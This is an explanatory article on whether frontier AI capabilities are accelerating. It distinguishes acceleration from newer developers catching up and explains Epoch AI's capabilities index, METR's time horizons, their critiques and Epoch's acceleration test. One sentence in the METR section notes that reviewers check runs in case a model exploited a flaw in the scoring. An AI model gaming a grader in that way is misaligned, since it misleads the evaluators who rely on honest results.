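# Is AI progress accelerating, and do fast advances by newer developers show it?

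## What acceleration means, and why catching up is a different thing

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is accelerating if the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, is advancing faster than it used to. This is different from how fast followers approach the frontier, since a follower can catch up quickly while the frontier advances at its old pace, and the frontier can speed up while every follower falls further behind. Between 2024 and 2026, several firms that had entered late, or had fallen behind and started again, took no more than a year or two to come close to the handful of companies that build the most capable models. Many observers read such a rise as a sign that AI as a whole is improving faster than before, but they are confusing the speed of the followers with the speed of the frontier.

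### Building and scoring a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a developer runs a large body of text, code and other material through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any text but follows instructions clumsily. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or solving an equation, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually also fine-tune the model on examples of instructions followed correctly. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and was undergoing reinforcement learning, and that its engineers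 had spent considerable time cleaning the fine-tuning data.

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

All of this uses compute, the calculation that goes into training, testing and running models. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its figure for OpenAI's o1, a speculative guess, is ten times as much. Most of a developer's compute spending goes on experiments rather than the final training run. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers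 MiniMax and Zhipu AI put together.

Testers score the finished model on benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark stops being useful for comparing new models once they get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, which leaves later models almost no room to score higher. Testers then bring in harder tasks, so new scores aren't comparable with old ones and can be lower even though no model has become worse. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced three old tests in its Intelligence Index in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 to 50, as The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. To compare models across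 years, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### The leaders and the newer developers

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in early December 2026, and their order depends on the test. In mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a few days later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places Fable 5.2 and Astra at the top of the ECI, though neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when Epoch's staff tried them on their own work. Fable's lead on the Artificial Analysis index depends on running it at maximum effort. One setting lower, the leading models tie at 62, according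 to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. People voting blind on the website Arena prefer Google's models. Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 seventh in the late-November ranking in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

These standings cover the public frontier, which includes only released models. The leaders hold back stronger systems, in some cases because they consider them too sensitive to release, so a newcomer can look closer to the leaders than it is.

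A newer developer is an organisation that entered frontier AI late or restarted from behind. The late entrants include Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make DeepSeek-R1 and the Kimi models. All three date from 2023. Meta restarted after its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put that company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a rebuilt effort. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Hindustan Times reports in *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, then the best on that list, and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Wang called the Muse models "true frontier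 models" in an interview with Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*.

### The claim

Stories like Meta's can make AI progress seem to be accelerating. Digital Trends' *Meta goes toe-to-toe with the big boys as it launches Muse Wonder* notes that nobody had considered the company a true contender until a few months earlier. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* told a similar story about Meta and SpaceX, whose Grok 4.6 had just scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index.

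A defender of the claim could build a fairly good argument from such cases. The leaders took many years to reach their present level, and newcomers now get most of the way there in one or two, some with a fraction of the compute. Several did so at around the same time in different countries, which suggests a common cause rather than one unusually gifted team. Building capable models must therefore have become easier. If so, it has become easier for the leaders too, who have more money, chips and experience, so the frontier must be rising faster than before. A newcomer that improves twice as fast as the leaders will also soon pass them, and the frontier will then advance at the newcomer's rate.

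The weak step in the argument is the inference from newcomers to leaders. Newcomers can advance more easily partly because others have already made the same advances, and the leaders get no such help at the frontier. The argument also depends on treating three things as one. Fast progress is a high rate of improvement. Acceleration is a rise in the frontier's rate of improvement on a stated scale. Catch-up is a follower's approach to the frontier, whatever the frontier itself is doing. A car holding a steady 120 kilometres an hour is fast but not accelerating, and a car closing on it from behind does not change its speed. On the ECI, Epoch AI finds a straight-line rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 a year for models without long reasoning. The frontier's pace therefore increased around the arrival of reasoning models and has been fast but steady since.

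### A newcomer 40 points behind

Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year throughout, about the pace Epoch AI measured on the ECI after April 2024, and a newcomer starts 40 points behind. If the newcomer is 8 points behind eighteen months later, it has gained about 36 points a year, more than twice the frontier's pace.

Over those eighteen months, the frontier rises by 22.5 points, and the gap in score between it and the newcomer's best model shrinks by 32. The newcomer therefore gains 54.5 points, or about 36 a year. A chart of the newcomer alone would show a line more than twice as steep as the frontier's, but the frontier's rate stays at 15 points a year throughout.

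The change looks just as dramatic when the newcomer's lag is measured in months, as the time since the frontier first reached the newcomer's present level. If the frontier was already rising at 15 points a year before the example begins, the lag shrinks from 32 months to a little over six.

In general,

newcomer's rate = frontier's rate + rate at which the gap closes,

which here is 36.3 = 15 + 21.3. A headline such as "from 40 points behind to 8 in eighteen months" gives only the last term. Had the frontier slowed to 5 points a year, the newcomer would have needed 26 points a year to produce the same headline. Had the frontier sped up to 25, it would have needed 46. Readers of the headline could not tell the three cases apart.

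The last term also cannot persist. At 21.3 points a year, the remaining gap would close in four and a half months, and after that the newcomer could rise only as fast as it pushed the frontier itself. Epoch AI argues that a firm short of compute can become more efficient by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models, but that only invention gives it a chance of overtaking them. It adds that catching up may still help, because it is easier to move ahead from close behind. As of September 2026, every model that had set a new high on the ECI since March 2023 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the newcomers' fast progress had not directly sped up the frontier.

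DeepSeek gives a real counterpart, with scores from Epoch AI:

| Date | DeepSeek's best model so far | Frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 95.6 (DeepSeek Coder 33B) | 126.2 | 30.6 |
| May 2024 | 124.6 (DeepSeek-V2) | 127.6 | 3.0 |
| January 2025 | 139.7 (DeepSeek-R1) | 142.7 | 3.0 |

From the first row to the last, DeepSeek gained 44 points at about 36 a year, the same rate as the invented newcomer. The middle row divides that gain into two periods. In the first six months, DeepSeek closed nearly the whole gap while the frontier hardly moved. In the next eight and a half months, both rose by 15 points, so the gap stayed the same, although the frontier had a real burst of progress as reasoning models arrived. The starting score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 84 to 103. It also belongs to a specialised coding model, so some of the early gain may only reflect the move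 to a general-purpose model. The later scores are uncertain by a few points as well.

People confuse acceleration with catching up partly because the two have happened at the same time. Epoch AI (2026) lists them as separate developments in 2025, reporting that capabilities were accelerating on leading benchmarks and that Chinese open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) were catching up with American ones.

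New developers can also make frontier progress look faster just by adding releases. If five companies publish models instead of three, new records may come more often and in smaller steps, even if the yearly gain is unchanged. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) accounts for this by drawing a line between successive record-setting models and taking a value for every day, so that months with many releases don't get extra weight.

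### Why exponential growth need not be acceleration

In everyday speech, "exponential" means very fast, or faster and faster. In mathematics, it means growth by the same factor in equal periods. Whether that counts as acceleration depends on the scale used to measure it.

Take the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Suppose it stands at one hour and doubles every six months. After two years it has gone from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. In hours, each half-year's gain is twice the one before. In doublings, each half-year brings exactly one. If *h*₀ is the starting horizon and *d* the doubling time, then

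*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*), and so log₂ *h*(*t*) = log₂ *h*₀ + *t*/*d*.

The second expression describes a straight line with slope 1/*d*. Steady exponential growth therefore has a constant speed on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors. It accelerates on that scale only if *d* shrinks, for instance from six months to four.

Both scales are valid, and an employer deciding what work to hand over may reasonably care about hours. But any exponential trend is always accelerating when measured in hours, so acceleration on that scale would not show that the trend had changed. Epoch AI therefore takes the logarithm of time horizons, which turns an exponential trend into a straight line, and tests for acceleration by looking for a bend away from that line. One of the curves it tries is exponential on the logarithmic scale, which makes it a double exponential in hours,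 with doubling times that keep getting shorter.

The ECI needs no such conversion, because steady progress already appears on it as a roughly straight line. Epoch AI relates the ECI to each benchmark by an S-shaped curve, so a steady rise in the index brings small gains while a benchmark is still too hard, large gains in the middle of its range, and small gains again near the top. On that benchmark alone, steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration followed by a stall. A newer developer whose models are crossing the middle of the range will therefore post very large gains even if its progress is ordinary.

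### The order of checks

It helps to check for acceleration at the frontier before looking at the newcomer. This requires a measure that covers the whole period, has not saturated, and has a stated scale on which steady progress is a straight line. If the best recent models do not lie above the line set by earlier ones, then catching up, however fast, does not show acceleration on that measure.

The next step is to compare the newcomer with the frontier on the date of its release, measuring the gap in points and the lag in months, and then to find out how it caught up. If the firm trained on a rival's outputs, its rise is evidence about how followers catch up. If it found a much cheaper method, the leaders may be able to use it too, in which case the firm's rise does bear on the frontier's future pace. After that, the question is whether compute, algorithmic efficiency or AI's own contribution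 to AI research is growing faster than before, since lasting acceleration needs something to drive it. The last step is to judge what the newcomer's release adds to the evidence, which may be very little if the frontier had already sped up.

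## Choosing a measure of capability

Testing for acceleration requires a measure that spans several years, but few benchmarks stay useful that long. According to Epoch AI, they tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models pass nearly every task. A benchmark that distinguished the models of 2023 is therefore little use for comparing those of 2026, and all earlier models would have scored roughly zero on one hard enough for 2026.

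Percentage scores are a poor unit of progress even before a benchmark saturates, because equal gains can remove very different shares of a model's errors. Rising from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of them, while rising from 89% to 99% removes ten-elevenths. Near the top, faults in the test also start to matter. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 98% and progress seems to have stopped.

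Scores on an old test and its harder replacement aren't comparable, so researchers need a common scale, which they build in two main ways. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks through models tested on more than one. METR, a research nonprofit, orders tasks by how long they take skilled people and calculates a time horizon for each model.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The statistics behind the ECI come from educational testing. Item response theory estimates test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. An examiner can then give each of fifty people a different random selection of questions and still report a score for each, as Livingston explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*.

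In the two-parameter version that Epoch AI uses, the chance of success is

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is its discrimination, which sets how sharply success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If the discrimination is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88% of the time. If the discrimination is 2, a model needs to be only one unit above to reach 88%. The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI treats a model's score on a whole benchmark as its chance of success, and estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together.

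A small example shows how this places two models that never took the same test. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, can serve as the link. In Epoch AI's data it scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a US school mathematics competition, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. Suppose that model A took only the mock competition and scored 45%, while model B took only FrontierMath and scored 30%. To keep the arithmetic short, let both tests have a discrimination of 1 and let GPT-5 mini's ability be 0. Turning the formula round gives θ = *b* + ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), and the rest follows:

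| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the mock competition | 0 − ln(0.78/0.22) | −1.27 |
| Difficulty of FrontierMath | 0 − ln(0.19/0.81) | 1.45 |
| Ability of model A | −1.27 + ln(0.45/0.55) | −1.47 |
| Ability of model B | 1.45 + ln(0.30/0.70) | 0.60 |

Model B is 2.07 units ahead, although its percentage score was 15 points lower. The size of that lead depends on the benchmarks' discriminations. If FrontierMath's discrimination were 2, the lead would shrink to 1.77 units. One linking model isn't enough to estimate the discriminations, so Epoch AI needs many models with results on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

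The scale is still arbitrary at this stage. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same, and so would doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving the discriminations. Two points have to be fixed, as the freezing and boiling points of water are on a thermometer. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If those two were 4 units apart in the example, each unit would equal 5 ECI points. GPT-5 mini's actual ECI is 142, so model A would get about 135 and model B about 145. Differences between scores can be compared, but ratios can't because the scale has no true zero, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

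The index also has practical limits. Epoch AI scores only models with at least four benchmark results, and a specialised model can score low while being very good in its own field. Because all scores are estimated jointly, new results slightly change the scores of old models, so a comparison should use scores from a single edition of the data. Some results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish poor results too.

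### How METR measures a time horizon

In early 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from single steps that take a person about a second to projects that take more than 20 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR turns them into a scale.

METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR pays them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the task counts as 40 minutes long, whereas an ordinary average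 would give 47. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, according to the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model has exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally METR fits a curve to the results. Alexander Barry, writing for METR (2026) in March, gives it as

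*P* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the same S-shape as before, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR doesn't estimate difficulty from the AI models' results, as Epoch AI does. It takes difficulty from the human timings.

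Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 60 minutes and β = 1 goes through all three points, so the 50% horizon is one hour. For the 80% horizon, setting *P* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

*t*₈₀ = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β),

which is 15 minutes here. A second model with the same 50% horizon and a steeper curve, with β = 2, would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. It would be more dependable on short tasks and worse on long ones.

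Because the curve has only one steepness for the whole range, better performance can lower a model's 50% horizon. METR's estimate of that horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, after a correction to the fitting method in March 2026, was about 12 hours. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The model had failed a few tasks that should have been trivial, and those failures had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint toward longer tasks. Removing them made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

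The 80% figure is the less certain of the two. Barry found that reasonable alternative curves can as much as double it for recent models. Jonas Moss instead estimates in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. Most of that error shifts every model by a similar factor, so it matters far less for measuring a trend than for deciding what work to give a model.

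### What a horizon of two hours means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, so a model may do much better on some than on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

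The people METR timed were also new to each project, as a new employee or a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project would usually need less time. The tasks are also less messy than most work: METR rates them on sixteen kinds of messiness, and the average task has about three. Nathan Witkin criticizes the measure on these grounds in *Against the METR graph* and adds that METR drew its human testers from a small, biased sample of its own peers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* confirms that METR recruits mainly through its staff's professional networks.

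Horizons can be very different for other kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, reports for METR (2026) that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A study of mathematical programming puzzles, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), likewise treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark that depends on the benchmark's tasks and human timings.

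These criticisms weaken a horizon more as a forecast of which jobs AI can take over than as a record of pace. If tidy tasks inflate every model's horizon by the same factor, the whole trend is higher but its growth rate is the same. That factor could change, for instance if developers train their newer models mainly on tidy tasks that software can grade. Horizons could then rise faster than performance on ordinary work.

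Individual time-horizon estimates are also very imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could therefore have been a statistical artefact. Time horizons saturate as other benchmarks do, but later. METR calls figures above 16 hours on this suite unreliable and has since introduced harder tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

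### Are the steps on these scales equal?

Saying that the frontier has sped up means comparing an earlier gain, low on the scale, with a later one higher up. The comparison works only if a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in this sense, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics argue that no measure of AI capability has this property, and that an apparent acceleration may be only an artifact of the scale.

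Test results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the curve used to convert percentage scores into ability. On the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of ability, as does a rise from 73% to 88%. Statisticians use that curve largely by convention, and a different S-shaped curve could fit the same results about as well but give different gaps between models. Even with the right curve, the scale would only measure a tendency to get benchmark questions right, and nobody knows whether that increases in proportion to general capability.

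The estimated time horizon rose by about seven hours from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If each hour represented an equal gain in capability, that one update in early 2026 would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the update is a more plausible gain of a little over one doubling. But there is some evidence that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, exponential growth in time horizons may reflect how human working time increases with difficulty, and the models may have been improving at a steady pace.

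The critics' most important point about acceleration is that new benchmarks could make recent progress look faster than it was. Both the ECI and time horizons rise faster from about 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks arrived at the same time, and most of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were best at. Adding such tests could tilt the scale towards the newest models' strengths.

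METR's suite also combines different kinds of tasks. The shortest are single steps, and the longer ones need many steps in a row. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of success on a one-step task rises by only three percentage points. On a thirty-step task where every step has to be right, it rises from 21% to 55%. Longer tasks may therefore separate models more sharply, and steady progress could seem to speed up once models move on to them. If both measures have this flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

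### How much of the trend survives

The objection can't be dismissed, because no amount of test data can prove that two steps on a scale are equal. But we can estimate how uneven the steps would have to be to explain a result. Scores on the ECI have risen 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without long reasoning. If the two groups were really improving at the same rate, a point on the reasoning models' part of the scale would have to represent only about two-fifths as much improvement as a point on the other part. A distortion that large is possible, but a much smaller one could explain a rise from 12 points a year to 14.

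The ECI is also partly protected against sharper tests, which exaggerate small differences, because Epoch AI estimates a separate discrimination for each benchmark. A sharper test should get a high discrimination, which shrinks the differences again. This works only to the extent that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. METR's method has no equivalent, since it fits one steepness to each AI model across all the tasks. There is therefore more reason to suspect a false bend in time horizons.

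Nguyen and Fithian tested the spacing of METR's scale using results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve whose slope could vary, and checked how well each version predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The flexible versions did better on all twelve of their measures, though mostly because of models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

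The curve they found is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Models of the GPT-4 era were crossing the flat stretch, so counting doublings overstates their progress relative to what came later.

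This affects the published trend less than it might seem to, because METR's straight-line formula smooths over the flat stretch, so its horizons don't jump when a model reaches it. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the results, they got almost exactly METR's published figures, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. The figures seem to be a good record of relative ability, even where they are wrong about the length of task a model could handle. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the match is partly luck and that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches. Their ability scores also rely on a logistic curve, so their result helps more with the concern about human time than with the deeper one about equal steps.

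A second check concerns errors in the human timings, which are large. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR's calculation treated the times as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from November 2026, carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

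If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. Kwa defends the method on the same grounds, arguing that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even fairly big errors have little effect on the slope. He considers the slope more important than any one model's horizon.

An error that affects only the long tasks is more serious, because it could make progress appear to speed up or slow down. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, those tasks would look too short and recent growth too slow. Kwa relays a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most of the longer tasks have no human timings, a consistent error in the estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration of 2025. The reanalysis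 is therefore good evidence that METR has the general pace about right, but weaker evidence about whether that pace has recently changed. It doesn't address the equal-interval objection, since even perfectly timed tasks could be unequal steps in capability.

### Which measure to use

The ECI is the better starting point for judging whether the frontier as a whole has sped up, because it covers more kinds of test and doesn't depend on human timings. The logarithm of the 50% time horizon is a useful check, and the better choice for questions about software work in particular. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a 10-point gain should come with a horizon about four times as long. If the two measures no longer rise together in this way, one may be close to its ceiling, or software skills may be improving at a different rate from other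 skills. Since both may share a flaw, a claim of acceleration is much more convincing if the acceleration also appears on a test whose tasks stayed the same throughout.

With either measure, the slope across many models is more reliable than the jump from one release to the next. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The ECI is also more practical for comparing a newer developer with the leaders, since METR tests only some models and warns against treating its list as complete. The lag in months depends only on when the frontier first reached the newcomer's level, so unlike the gap in points, it doesn't change when the scale is stretched or squeezed, as long as the models stay in the same order. Both the lag and the gap can make a newcomer look closer to the frontier than it is if it has tuned its models to the benchmarks.

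A single benchmark is still the best tool for a narrow question, such as which of two current models is better at mathematics, provided neither scores near the top or bottom of the benchmark's range. Employers deciding what to delegate will learn more by trying a model on their own work. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and Kwa estimates that measuring even a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. No current suite has close to that many.

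## Testing whether the frontier has sped up

If the frontier has sped up, the newest frontier models will be above the trend line set by earlier ones. A flexible curve will fit past data more closely than a straight line, even if it is only following random variation, so the two have to be compared by how well they predict models released after the data used to fit them. Epoch AI published a test of this kind in April 2026.

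### How Epoch AI ran the test

The test covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built for it. One index combines several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. The other uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *y* is the score, *t* is time in years, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

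| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for non-reasoning models, another for reasoning models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump and change of slope between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a breakpoint | Constant, or changing once |
| Log-augmented | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but by less each year |
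| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises, faster for larger *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added the next model to the fitting data, refitted every curve, and repeated the process through the rest of the record. The main measure was the root mean square error over the following six months. This is the square root of the average squared miss, so one miss of 4 points counts as much as four misses of 2. Epoch AI chose the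 six-month window in advance, as a compromise between testing forecasts properly and working with a short record.

One round is easy to reproduce with the ECI scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026. Let the fitting data end on 10 June 2025, the day OpenAI released o3-pro. From GPT-4 in March 2023 up to that day, ten models had set a new high, and the last five were reasoning models. A single line through all ten rises 11.9 points a year, while a line through the five reasoning models alone rises 14.4. They give these predictions for some later record-setters:

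| Model | Released | Actual ECI | Single line | Reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.5 | 150.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 149.5 | 152.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 150.9 | 154.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 157.5 | 162.6 |

Over the first six months, which cover the first three models, the root mean square error is 1.9 points for the single line and 1.8 for the reasoning line, which is hardly a difference. A year after the cutoff, the reasoning line is almost exactly right and the single line is 5 points too low. One round with a six-month horizon can easily fail to distinguish two curves with very different long-run forecasts, which is why Epoch AI averaged over many rounds.

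To check that no single model had decided the outcome, it also left out one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the daily values, and tested whether another curve came first. It prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only record-setting models and one that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

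### Three measures sped up and one did not

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single linear trend from 2023 onwards. Across the three measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

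On each measure, several of the other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because curves that are nearly identical over the past three years diverge quickly afterwards. Two straight lines mean that the frontier sped up once and now advances steadily, while a quadratic means that it is still speeding up. The test is much stronger evidence that the frontier sped up than that it is still doing so.

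The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The mathematics index and the ECI both include FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, and all three measures lean towards mathematics and programming. A year of unusually fast progress in mathematical reasoning would therefore raise more than one of them.

The split into reasoning and non-reasoning models groups together several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers began using much more compute to run their models, relied more on reinforcement learning, and had models write out long chains of working before answering. In its September update, Epoch AI counts every model after OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so the label partly reflects release date. The better fit of two lines can't show which of these changes caused the speed-up.

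WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line best predicted progress on it. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Another possible explanation is that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the earlier slope is uncertain and the test could miss a real change of pace. The result is therefore only weak evidence that this skill didn't speed up, though it is still a reason not to assume that every skill did.

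### Telling a jump from a steeper slope

A single large advance can look like a permanently faster pace. Suppose the frontier gains 6 points a year, and one of three things happens at the start of the second year: a new method adds 5 points once, progress speeds up to 14 points a year, or developers start releasing models twice as often. The yearly gains would be:

| What happens in year 2 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
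|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump of 5 points | 6 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Steeper slope | 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Twice as many releases | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At the end of year 2, the jump looks very much like acceleration because the yearly gain has almost doubled. Only the year 3 data can show whether it is. The extra releases would double the number of announcements without changing anything in the table.

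The newest ECI trend shows both a jump and a steeper slope. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6. The jump was therefore nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162.0, about 18 points above where the non-reasoning line would have been if it had continued. The jump accounts for a quarter of that difference, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

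More frequent releases can't explain the change of slope either. New highs came 4.6 times a year on the non-reasoning line and added an average of 1.3 points each, compared with 6.9 times a year and 2.2 points on the reasoning line. If developers had only been releasing the same progress in smaller portions, the gains would have shrunk.

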